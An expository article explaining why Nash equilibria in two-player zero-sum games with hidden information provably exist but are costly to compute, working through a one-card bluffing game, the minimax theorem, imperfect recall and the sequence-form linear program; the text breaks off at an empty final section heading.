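# Why Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information are easy to prove to exist but hard to compute

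## Games with hidden information and what it means to solve one

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chess, rock-paper-scissors and two-player poker are examples. Game theory describes perfect play in these games by a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that finite games of this kind have best strategies, provided the players may randomise, and John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

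An equilibrium can be proven to exist long before anyone computes one. In poker, where each player holds cards that the other can't see, finding one took decades. Burch (2017), in *Time and Space*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Alberta, describes how a team there solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest version of poker that people commonly play. It was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved. The delay was due partly to the game's size and partly to the hidden cards, which rule out the usual shortcut of solving one position at a time from the end of the game backwards.

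### Trees, chance and information sets

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Play starts at the root, every branch is a possible move, and every leaf is a possible ending, labeled with the amount player 1 wins. Player 2 wins the negative of that amount. (If the two payoffs always added up to some other constant, subtracting it from one player's payoffs would make the game zero-sum without changing the strategy.) At some points, called chance nodes, a die roll or a dealt card determines the next branch, with probabilities that both players know.

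Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players always know which point of the game tree they have reached. A poker player knows only that the current position is one of several. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must choose each move with the same probability at every position in the group. These positions must all offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the moves available.

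By Burch's test, a game has imperfect information if some player has to act without knowing something that a player who moved earlier knew. Private cards and concealed moves meet this test. Dice alone do not, because in backgammon neither player knows anything about the next roll that the other doesn't. The same is true of the shared cards that lie face down in the middle of a poker table. Rock-paper-scissors has no cards or dice, yet it is a game of imperfect information. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows it as a tree in which player 1 picks first and player 2 picks without seeing the choice. The tree has 13 positions, nine of them endings, and the three positions where player 2 moves form a single information set.

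### A one-card bluffing game

Burch uses a very small poker game to show how hidden information affects good play. Player 1 receives a jack or a king with equal chance. Player 2 always holds a queen, which both players know, so only player 1's card is hidden. With the king, player 1 always bets. With the jack, player 1 can either check, which ends the game and loses to the queen, or bluff by betting. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds or calls. The payoffs are those of a hand in which each player puts in one chip at the start and a bet adds one more.

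| Player 1's card | Player 1's move | Player 2's reply | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | check | none | −1 |
| Jack | bet | fold | +1 |
| Jack | bet | call | −2 |
| King | bet | fold | +1 |
| King | bet | call | +2 |

Player 2 has one information set, and it contains two positions: player 1 has bet with the jack, or player 1 has bet with the king.

Suppose player 1 never bluffs and player 2 knows this. Then a bet always means a king, so player 2 folds to it. Player 1 loses one chip on every jack and wins one on every king, for an average of 0. Now suppose player 1 always bluffs and player 2 knows this. Player 1 bets every hand, so player 2 learns nothing about the card from a bet. Folding would lose player 2 one chip every hand, while calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of 0. Player 2 therefore calls, and player 1 again averages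 0.

Both of these plans are predictable, so player 2 has a good reply to each. Suppose player 1 instead tosses a coin on every jack and bluffs on heads. If player 2 always folds to a bet, the jack breaks even on average and the king wins one chip, for an overall average of 1/2. If player 2 always calls, the jack loses 1.5 chips on average and the king wins two, for an overall average of 1/4. Either way, player 1 averages more than 0. This works even if player 2 knows about the coin, as long as the result of each toss stays secret.

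Burch points out that the reasoning is circular. Player 2 needs some idea of how often player 1 bluffs to interpret a bet, and player 1 needs some idea of how player 2 will interpret a bet to decide how often to bluff.

### Pure, mixed and behaviour strategies

A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies one action at every information set a player might face. In the bluffing game, each player has two pure strategies. Player 1 either bluffs with the jack or checks it, and player 2 either folds to a bet or calls. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player draws one plan before the game begins and follows it to the end. A behaviour strategy is a separate probability distribution over the actions at each information set, and the player draws an action only on arriving there.

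In the bluffing game each player has a single real decision, so mixed and behaviour strategies are the same. In longer games they look different. A player with three information sets and two actions at each has eight pure strategies, so a mixed strategy consists of eight probabilities, while a behaviour strategy needs only three, one per information set. Whether this shorter description loses anything depends on the player's memory.

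A player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses left or right again. With a mixed strategy, the player can draw "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half, so the two choices always match. No behaviour strategy can do this, because the second draw cannot depend on the forgotten first choice. With a behaviour strategy, the choices always match only if the player always goes left or always goes right.

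Perfect recall excludes such cases by requiring that no player ever forgets what they once knew or did. Formally, the paths to any two positions in the same information set must take the player who moves there through the same sequence of their own information sets, with the same action at each. Kuhn's theorem, from 1953, is that under this condition every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, meaning one that reaches every position with the same probability. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that most textbooks give only this half, although Harold Kuhn also proved the converse: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game has perfect recall. Poker has perfect recall as long as the players remember what they have seen and done. Most of the literature assumes perfect recall because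 games without it are awkward to work with, and some of them have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. If player 1 bets with every king and tosses a coin to decide whether to bet with each jack, one bet in three is a bluff. Player 2 then loses an average of 2/3 of a chip by calling a bet and a whole chip by folding, so calling every time is the best response. Player 2 needs to know player 1's bluffing frequency to work this out, because the odds on the hidden card depend on how player 1 chose to act earlier.

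That reply didn't need any randomness. A mixed strategy earns an average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so against any fixed opponent some pure strategy does at least as well as any other strategy. Randomising is useful only because the opponent may adjust.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is optimal against those of the others. With two players, each strategy is a best response to the other. The bluffing game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If player 1 never bluffs, player 2 should always fold. If player 2 always folds, player 1 should bluff every time and win one chip a hand. Player 2 should then start calling, so player 1 should stop bluffing, which makes folding best for player 2 again. In the equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with one jack in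 three and player 2 calls two bets in three, and player 1 wins an average of 1/3 of a chip a hand.

That 1/3 is the value of the game, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can hold player 1 to. The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does against a best response than the value of the game. Never bluffing earns 0 against a best response, so its exploitability is 1/3, and always bluffing is just as bad. The coin toss earns 1/4 against a best response, so its exploitability is 1/12. A player 2 who always calls loses 1/2 to an opponent who never bluffs, for an exploitability of 1/6. One who always folds loses 1 chip against a best response, for an exploitability of 2/3. For a pair of strategies, Burch averages the two players' exploitabilities, and this average is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium.

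Exploitability measures only the worst case. As Schmid points out, a very strong chess player with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a player who resigns on the first move.

### What "solved" means

Solving a two-player zero-sum game means finding a Nash equilibrium of it. Brown and Sandholm (2019) justify this usage by the protection an equilibrium gives. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is a best response to player 1's, and because the game is zero-sum, a best response for player 2 leaves player 1 with the least possible. So if player 1 keeps to the equilibrium strategy, player 1 gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. The same argument protects player 2. Where the rules favour one seat, as they do in the bluffing game, a player who alternates between the seats and plays the equilibrium strategy in each can still be sure of not losing on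 average.

A second property, just as important in practice, is that when a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, the players don't have to prepare for the same one. Suppose player 1's payoff is v in one equilibrium and w in another. Player 1's strategy from the first earns at least v against any opponent, and player 2's strategy from the second holds any opponent to at most w. When these two strategies meet, the payoff is at least v and at most w, so v is no larger than w. Pairing the other two strategies shows that w is no larger than v. The two values are therefore equal, and the crossed pairs are also equilibria, because neither player can improve on the common value by switching strategies. Nash called this property interchangeability, and he called a game "solvable" if its equilibria have it.

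An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy aimed at a particular opponent's mistakes. If player 2 folds to every bet, player 1 could win a full chip per hand by always bluffing, while the equilibrium strategy wins only 1/3 of a chip on average, as it does against any player 2. Similarly, choosing each option in rock-paper-scissors a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm note that an equilibrium player does profit from mistakes in more complicated games, where opponents have many ways to choose an action that is simply worse. But the equilibrium player doesn't look for those mistakes, and a player who does has to leave the equilibrium and become exploitable.

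For large games, "solved" usually means solved to a very close approximation. Burch, Michael Bowling and other colleagues proposed calling a game essentially solved when a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish the computed strategies from an exact equilibrium with statistical confidence. Their solution of limit hold'em meets this standard.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, both properties generally fail. In a version of the game of Chicken that Schmid uses, two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go they crash and lose 100 each. The game has an equilibrium in which the first driver stops and the second goes, and another in which they do the reverse. If each driver plays the equilibrium in which the other stops, both go and each loses 100, even though each has played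 an equilibrium strategy. The proof above breaks down because one driver's loss is no longer the other's gain, so the reply that is best for one driver need not be the worst for the other.

The crossroads problem also arises in three-player games, even when the payoffs add up to zero. Any two-player game, including the crossroads game, can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no moves and whose payoff offsets the sum of the other two. This leaves the original problem in place. Brown and Sandholm give an example with three active players, the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space evenly, and players who choose one independently will probably end up unevenly spaced.

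The problem is subtler in three-player poker. Even three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards, one card per player and a single round of betting, has an infinite family of equilibria, as Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. In the variant that *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) covers, player 2 can, at some stakes, shift profit between the other two players without reducing her own, so one of them can lose money without changing strategy. When Brown and Sandholm built a program for six-player poker, they abandoned equilibrium as the goal and aimed to beat strong human professionals consistently.

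## Why an equilibrium always exists

Every finite two-player zero-sum game, including the bluffing game, has an equilibrium. To prove this, mathematicians replace the game tree with a table of numbers, then show that the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least player 2 can hold player 1 to.

### From a tree to a table

A finite tree has finitely many information sets with finitely many actions at each, so each player has finitely many pure strategies. Once both players have picked one, the outcome depends only on chance, and player 1's average payoff over the deals is a single number. The matrix form of the game is the table of these numbers, with a row for each of player 1's pure strategies and a column for each of player 2's. The bluffing game has two rows and two columns.

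| | Player 2 folds | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Player 1 always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

The 1/2, for example, comes from losing one chip on each jack and winning two on each king.

Let A be the table. A mixed strategy for player 1 is a list p of probabilities, one per row, and a mixed strategy for player 2 is a list q of probabilities, one per column. Player 1's average payoff is (pA)ⱼ when player 1 plays p and player 2 plays column j, (Aq)ᵢ when player 1 plays row i and player 2 plays q, and pAq when player 1 plays p and player 2 plays q.

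Now suppose player 1 has to announce p before play, keeping only the result of the random draw secret, and player 2 replies with the column that is worst for player 1. Player 1 should choose the p that gives the highest average payoff against that reply. Let u be that payoff. If player 2 has to announce q instead, player 2 should choose the q that gives player 1's best row the lowest average payoff. Let v be that payoff. When the players use these two strategies, the average payoff pAq is at least u and at most v, so u can't exceed v, and neither player gains by announcing first.

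With pure strategies only, announcing first can hurt. In the bluffing game, player 1 can guarantee only 0 by announcing a row, and player 2 can hold player 1 to no less than 1/2 by announcing a column. With mixed strategies, u equals v in every finite table. This is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games").

If u = v, then pAq equals both. Player 1 cannot get more than v against q, and player 2 cannot push the payoff below u against p, so p and q are best responses to each other and form an equilibrium. Their payoff is the value of the game.

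### The two problems as linear programs

A linear program is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of variables, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those variables. Both announcing problems are linear programs.

- Player 1 maximises u, subject to (pA)ⱼ ≥ u for every column j. The probabilities in p are non-negative and add up to 1.
- Player 2 minimises v, subject to (Aq)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i. The probabilities in q are non-negative and add up to 1.

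The constraints keep the variable u at or below the payoff in every column, so the largest u they allow is the payoff in the worst column.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that gives the tightest bound on the original's optimal value. We get a bound by taking a weighted average of the constraints, where the constraint for column j has nonnegative weight qⱼ and the weights add up to 1. This gives u ≤ pAq. Since pAq is a weighted average of the row payoffs (Aq)ᵢ, it is at most the largest of them. Every choice of weights therefore gives an upper limit on what player 1 can guarantee, and the tightest limit comes from the weights that make the largest row payoff as small as possible. Finding those weights is player 2's problem, so the two players' programs are duals, and the weights are player 2's strategy.

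By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, if both programs in such a pair have a solution that satisfies their constraints, then their best values are equal. Both programs here have one, because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if u is low enough in one program or v is high enough in the other. So the best value of u equals the best value of v. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) derives the minimax theorem this way.

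In the bluffing game, let b be the probability that player 1 bluffs with a jack and c the probability that player 2 calls a bet. Player 1's constraints are u ≤ b, from the fold column, and u ≤ (1 − b)/2, from the call column. Raising b loosens the first and tightens the second, so the best b makes the two bounds equal, which gives b = 1/3 and u = 1/3. Player 2's constraints are v ≥ c/2, from the row that never bluffs, and v ≥ 1 − c, from the row that always bluffs. These bounds are equal at c = 2/3, where v = 1/3.

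Duality also gives a short proof that player 1 can't do better. Averaging the fold and call constraints with player 2's equilibrium probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, gives u ≤ b/3 + (1 − b)/3 = 1/3. The b cancels, so no bluffing frequency can guarantee more than 1/3 of a chip. A claimed solution to any such table can be checked by comparing what each player's strategy guarantees.

Von Neumann didn't prove the theorem this way in 1928. According to Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), he did not yet see it as a theorem about linear inequalities or connect it with fixed points, although the literature gives the opposite impression. The link to linear programming came in October 1947, when George Dantzig explained the early ideas of the field to von Neumann. Von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were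 equivalent.

In 1951 Dantzig showed how to turn any linear program and its dual into a zero-sum game. If the game's solution gives the last row positive probability, dividing by that probability yields solutions to both programs. But a solution can give the last row probability zero even though that row does as well as the others, and then we learn nothing about the programs. Ilan Adler fixed this problem in 2013, and von Stengel gives another fix that adds one row to Dantzig's game. With Adler's fix, a method for solving every zero-sum table can also solve every linear program, or certify that it has no optimal solution. Finding an equilibrium of a table is therefore no easier, in general, than linear programming.

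### A proof from scratch

The argument so far relies on strong duality, which itself needs a proof. A half-page proof by Lynn Loomis does not use strong duality. Von Stengel reproduces Loomis's proof, thinks it should be the standard one in textbooks, and notes that few people know it.

The proof is by induction on the size of the table. In a table with one row and one column, u and v both equal the only entry. For a larger table, we assume that the theorem holds for all smaller ones, and let p and q be the row and column players' best strategies to announce. These exist because the payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. If every row has expected payoff v against q and every column has expected payoff u against p, then pAq equals both u and v, so u = v. Otherwise, some row has expected payoff less than v against q, or some column has expected payoff more than u against p. The two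 cases work the same way with the players swapped, so we consider only the row case.

Deleting this row leaves at least one other, because v is what player 1's best row earns against q. The smaller table has a value, w, by assumption. Player 1 can also guarantee w in the full table by never using the deleted row, so w is at most u.

Suppose w were less than v. In the smaller table, player 2 has a strategy q* that holds every remaining row to at most w. Let player 2 play q* with a small probability ε and q with probability 1 − ε. Each remaining row then earns at most (1 − ε)v + εw, which is less than v. The deleted row earns less than v against q, so it also earns less than v against this mixture if ε is small enough. Player 2 can therefore hold every row below v, which contradicts the definition of v as the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. So w is at least v. Since w ≤ u ≤ v,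 all three are equal.

The proof is easy to follow but doesn't help find an equilibrium, because it starts from the best strategies and then shows that their payoffs match. The theorem can also be proved using linear programming or a process in which both players repeatedly adjust to past results, and both of these methods do find an equilibrium.

### What Nash added

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves in about a page that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players and any payoffs. The linear programs can't prove this because they rely on player 2 wanting to minimise player 1's payoff, which is only true in zero-sum games. With three players, player 1's payoff also depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear.

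Nash treated a set of strategies, one for each player, as a single point in a space. One point "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second, so an equilibrium is a point that counters itself. To prove that one exists, Nash used a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, at David Gale's suggestion. Roughly, suppose a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a non-empty set of points in the same region. If each of these sets is convex and the rule has no sudden breaks (formally, its graph is closed), then some point belongs to its own set. In Nash's proof, the rule assigns to each point the set of points that counter it. These sets are convex because any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and the graph is closed because the payoffs vary continuously.

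In the bluffing game the region is a square, with b along one side and c along the other. Player 1's best response is to bluff every time if c is below 2/3 and never if c is above it. Player 2's best response is to call every time if b is above 1/3 and never if b is below it. At b = 1/3 and c = 2/3 both players are indifferent, so every point in the square is a pair of best responses to this one, including the point itself.

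Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no procedure for finding it. The obvious procedure, repeatedly switching each player to a best response, fails even here. Players who start from pure strategies cycle forever. When one always folds, the other switches to always bluffing. The first then always calls, the other stops bluffing, and the first goes back to always folding.

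Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call Nash's existence proof "famously nonconstructive" and point out that the dynamics in the proof do not converge to an equilibrium. They show that the same failure affects every way of adjusting strategies that meets a minimal set of requirements. Two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve than most, because linear programming can find their equilibria. Burch notes that an equilibrium is hard to compute, or even to approximate, when there are more than two players or the payoffs don't add up to a constant.

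### From a mixed strategy back to the tree

The equilibrium from the table is in mixed strategies, but a player in a long game would much rather have a behaviour strategy. Kuhn's theorem guarantees an equivalent one whenever the player has perfect recall, and the course notes *Lecture 13* (Sakos, 2025) give the conversion.

Each action has a total, which is the summed probability of all the pure strategies that choose it and all of the player's own earlier actions leading to it. This total is the player's contribution to the chance that the action is reached and taken. Dividing it by the total for the player's previous action gives the behaviour strategy's probability of taking the action.

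Suppose a player using a mixed strategy can bet or check in the first round and, only if they bet, can bet or check again in the second.

| Plan for round one | Plan for round two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| bet | bet | 0.3 |
| bet | check | 0.1 |
| check | bet | 0.2 |
| check | check | 0.4 |

The total for betting in round one is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the total for betting in both rounds is 0.3. So the behaviour strategy bets with probability 0.4 in round one and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 in round two. Adding up every plan that bets in round two would wrongly give 0.5, because the third plan never reaches round two. Multiplying the new probabilities along the path gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which matches the total for betting in both rounds. If the player never reaches an information set, the total for the previous action is zero and any probabilities will do. Sakos makes the actions equally likely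 in that case.

Perfect recall makes the totals well defined because each information set then has only one sequence of the player's own actions leading to it. If several sequences led to the same set, the right probability could depend on which one had occurred, and the player wouldn't know.

The two strategies reach every ending with the same probability against any opponent, so the behaviour strategy guarantees the same expected payoff as the mixed strategy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall therefore has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

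### Where existence fails

That last result can fail without perfect recall. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave a finite game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), presented it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter, Player 1, picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper jumps left or right without knowing what the shooter chose. The shooter gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise.

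If the goalkeeper favours one side, the shooter should aim for the other, and if the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper should cover it. So in an equilibrium, neither player can favour a side. But it is not an equilibrium for both players to toss a fair coin at every decision. The shooter's choices would match half the time, and the goalkeeper would guess wrong on half of those, so a goal would come one time in four and the average payoff would be 0. The shooter could do better by choosing left both times, which scores half the time and averages 1, but then the goalkeeper would always jump left.

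If the shooter announces a behaviour strategy first, the most they can guarantee is 0, but if the goalkeeper announces first, they can hold the shooter only to 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal, whatever kind of strategy the players are allowed to use. They also show that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is computationally hard in games with imperfect recall.

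The matrix proof still holds for the shoot-out. Its table has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the shooter plans "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half, for an average of 1. But this mixed strategy can't be converted to a behaviour strategy, as with the earlier player who forgot a choice of left or right. Allowing the mixed strategy is a dubious remedy, because a plan made in advance gives the shooter the memory that the rules took away. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) attributes to Kuhn's original treatment the argument that behaviour strategies are the more natural choice here, because they require no memory.

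Forgetting can also make mixed strategies worse than randomizing separately at each decision. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driver who passes several identical exits and can't remember having passed any. The driver earns 6 by continuing twice and then exiting, and nothing otherwise. A pure strategy has to do the same thing at every exit, so it earns 0, and a mixed strategy, which picks a pure strategy at random, earns 0 as well. A driver who decides afresh at each exit, continuing with probability 2/3, earns 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9 on average.

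One response is to use a weaker definition of equilibrium. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) defines "multiselves" equilibria, which exist in every finite game. They treat a forgetful player as several separate decision-makers, each of whom takes the others' behaviour as given. In the shoot-out, tossing a fair coin at every decision is stable in this sense. The shooter gains nothing by changing either choice alone while the other is still random, and so settles for 0.

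Infinite games can lack an equilibrium for a different reason. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 wins one unit if player 2's number is larger by less than 1/2. The players tie if the numbers are equal or player 2's is larger by exactly 1/2. Otherwise player 1 wins one unit. Even with mixed strategies, player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of no more than 1/3, and player 2 cannot hold that payoff below 3/7. The game has no value because the payoff jumps at the ties. If all ties counted as wins for the same player, whichever player that was, the game would have a value.

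One way to avoid the problem is to allow only finitely many numbers, spaced along a grid. Each such game has an equilibrium and a value, by the minimax theorem, but we may learn little about the original infinite game from that value. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, found that as the grid gets finer, the values can settle between 1/3 and 3/7, at one end of that range, or even outside it.

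### What the table leaves out

Poker with a fixed deck and whole chips is finite, and its players have perfect recall, so none of these exceptions apply. The existence proof needs no special treatment of the hidden cards, which affect only how the table is drawn up, because they limit which plans a player can have.

If player 2 could see player 1's card in the bluffing game, player 2 could respond differently to each card, which would add two columns.

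| | Fold always | Call always | Call only the jack | Call only the king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always bluff | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

When player 2 can see the card, player 1 can guarantee 0 by never bluffing, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by calling only the jack. The value drops from 1/3 to 0, and neither player needs to randomise. We can find these strategies without the table by working out player 2's best reply to each card separately, then player 1's best move. When the card is hidden, player 2 must respond the same way to both cards, and the best response depends on how often player 1 bluffs.

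The same proof works in both cases. It treats each game as a single simultaneous choice of complete plans, made before any card is dealt. Each pair of plans has an average payoff, which doesn't record the order of moves. The payoff table for a long game has a row for every complete plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

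## What it costs to compute an equilibrium from the whole game tree

Linear programming finds an equilibrium from a payoff table in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. But the table can be exponentially larger than the game tree, and the tree can be exponentially larger than the rules of the game. Whether the problem is hard therefore depends on which of these sizes we measure the running time against.

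### How fast the table grows

A player with thirty information sets and two actions at each has 2³⁰ pure strategies, a little over a billion. If both players have this many, the payoff table has more than 10¹⁸ entries.

A game with a table this large can still have a small tree. In Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of three. Player 1 can bet another chip or pass. Player 2 then has the same choice, and if player 2 bets after a pass, player 1 gets one more chance to bet. If only one player has bet, that player wins the other's chip. Otherwise the higher card wins. Each player can face two decisions with each card, so each has six information sets and 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

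Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, count the strategies for a deck of k cards. Player 2 has 4ᵏ. Player 1 has 3ᵏ if we merge strategies that differ only in decisions that player 1's own first bet rules out, which leaves 27 of 64 in the three-card game. With fifteen cards, each player has thirty information sets and player 2 has 4¹⁵ strategies, yet the whole tree has only 1,891 positions.

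von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, traces this growth to "parallel" information sets, which a player's own earlier moves do not separate. A player's decisions with different cards are an example. A player who holds the 3 has no use for a plan about the 2, but a complete plan must cover both cards, and every way of playing one can go with every way of playing the other. The numbers of options therefore multiply.

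### Sequences instead of complete plans

A behaviour strategy is much shorter than a mixed one, but its probabilities can't serve directly as the variables of a linear program, because a linear program allows only weighted sums of its variables and payoffs depend on products of behaviour probabilities. In the earlier two-round example, the player bets with probability 0.4 in round one and 0.75 in round two, and so makes both bets with probability 0.4 × 0.75. If both probabilities are variables, their product is not a weighted sum of them.

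The solution is to make the product itself a variable. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the path to some point in the tree, ignoring the opponent's moves and chance. Its realisation probability is the product of the probabilities with which the player takes those actions, which is the chance that the player would carry out the whole sequence if the opponent's moves and the deal allowed it. Realisation probabilities are the totals we used to convert a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy.

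A list of numbers x, one per sequence, describes a strategy exactly when it meets these conditions:

- The empty sequence, in which the player has not yet acted, has x = 1.
- No x is negative.
- At each information set, the sequences that add one of the available actions have values of x that sum to the x of the sequence leading there.

In the example, betting twice has weight 0.3 and betting then checking has weight 0.1, and these weights add up to the 0.4 for the first bet. All the conditions are linear, and dividing the weights as before recovers the behaviour strategy.

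With perfect recall, each action at an information set ends exactly one sequence, and only the empty sequence has no last action. A player therefore has one more sequence than the total number of actions at their information sets. Options at parallel information sets add to the number of sequences, whereas they multiply the number of pure strategies. A player in Kuhn poker has 13 sequences and 64 pure strategies, and a player with 30 decisions between two actions has 61 sequences and about a billion pure strategies.

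The payoffs also stay linear. The probability of reaching an ending is the product of the two players' realisation probabilities for it and the probability of the chance events on the way. If we fix one player's strategy, the average payoff is therefore a weighted sum of the other player's realisation probabilities. The sequence form describes a game by its sequences, their payoffs and the linear conditions.

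I. V. Romanovskii published the idea behind the sequence form in Russian in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel turned it into a practical algorithm for two-player zero-sum games in 1994.

### The linear program

In the bluffing game, player 1's only real choice is what to do with a jack. Player 1 therefore has three sequences: the empty one, checking the jack and bluffing with it. Player 2's three are the empty one, folding and calling. The table below gives player 1's payoff for each pair of sequences that leads to an ending, multiplied by the 1/2 chance of being dealt the relevant card. All other pairs get 0.

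| | Player 2 has not acted | Fold | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has made no choice (king) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Check the jack | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluff with the jack | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Let b again be the probability of bluffing with a jack, so that checking has realisation probability 1 − b. Let w be the part of player 1's average payoff that comes from hands in which player 2 has to respond to a bet. Player 2 will choose the response that makes w smallest. If player 2 folds, w is 1/2 + b/2, and if player 2 calls, w is 1 − b. The rest of player 1's payoff comes from checked jacks and equals −(1 − b)/2. Player 1's linear program is therefore to maximise u, subject to:

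- u ≤ w − (1 − b)/2
- w ≤ 1/2 + b/2
- w ≤ 1 − b
- 0 ≤ b ≤ 1

The best b makes the two limits on w equal, which gives b = 1/3 and w = 2/3. Then u = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the value we found from the payoff table.

In a larger game, the program has a variable like w for each of player 2's information sets. For each action there, one constraint limits this variable to at most what player 1 would collect if player 2 took that action. This amount is the sum of the payoffs from endings that follow without another decision by player 2 and the variables for player 2's possible next information sets. With these constraints, the program accounts for player 2's best response without listing player 2's plans. Player 2's strategy comes from the dual program, as it did with the payoff table.

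The linear program has at most one sequence for each position in the tree and one set of conditions for each information set, so its size is linear in the size of the tree. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so computing an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall takes time polynomial in the size of its tree. The exponential growth came from using the table, not from the hidden cards.

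Koller and Pfeffer tested both methods on Kuhn poker with growing decks and on a game that models arms inspections. The table method could not handle the larger games. With the sequence form, solving the linear program for the largest poker game took less than ten seconds on a 1990s computer, and most of the total running time went into building the program. Bluffing follows from the payoffs alone. In the solution for eight cards, player 1 often opens with a bet on the lowest card, somewhat less often on the second lowest, never on the middle cards, and more often again on the high ones.

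### Playing well after a mistake

An equilibrium strategy can play badly at points that an equilibrium opponent never reaches. Suppose we add an option to the bluffing game that lets player 1 end the game at the start by offering player 2 a choice of five or ten chips. Player 1 would never do this in equilibrium, since it loses at least five chips, while equilibrium play wins 1/3 of a chip on average. So a strategy for player 2 that takes the five chips can still be part of an equilibrium, and the linear program may return it. Against an opponent who does make the offer, player 2 would then get five chips fewer than were available.

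Game theorists deal with this by refining the definition of equilibrium, and the refined equilibria can also be computed in polynomial time. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, modify the 1994 linear program so that it produces a sequential equilibrium. There, each player plays optimally at every information set, including those that play never reaches, given consistent beliefs about the hidden position.

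Many refinements require every action to have a small positive probability, then let that probability shrink to zero. In the example, player 1 now sometimes makes the offer by accident, so player 2 does strictly better by taking ten chips. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) covers a stricter version, in which worse mistakes must be much rarer than milder ones. If one action at an information set has a lower payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times as large, where ε is a small number that shrinks to zero.

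Solving the game with one very small ε does not give the exact answer, because the equilibrium is defined as a limit as ε goes to zero. The sequence form adds a complication, which Ganzfried illustrates with a game in which only player 1 moves. Player 1 can take 1 chip immediately, or continue and then choose between 1 chip and nothing. Taking the chip immediately is best, because a player who continues might slip at the second choice. As ε shrinks, the realisation probability of continuing goes to zero, and so does that of continuing and then taking the chip. These limits do not determine what player 1 should do after continuing, but the ratio of the second probability to the first tends to 1, so player 1 should take the chip. Ganzfried's algorithm finds formulas that hold for every sufficiently small ε and takes the limits of these ratios, in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

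### Why the players must remember

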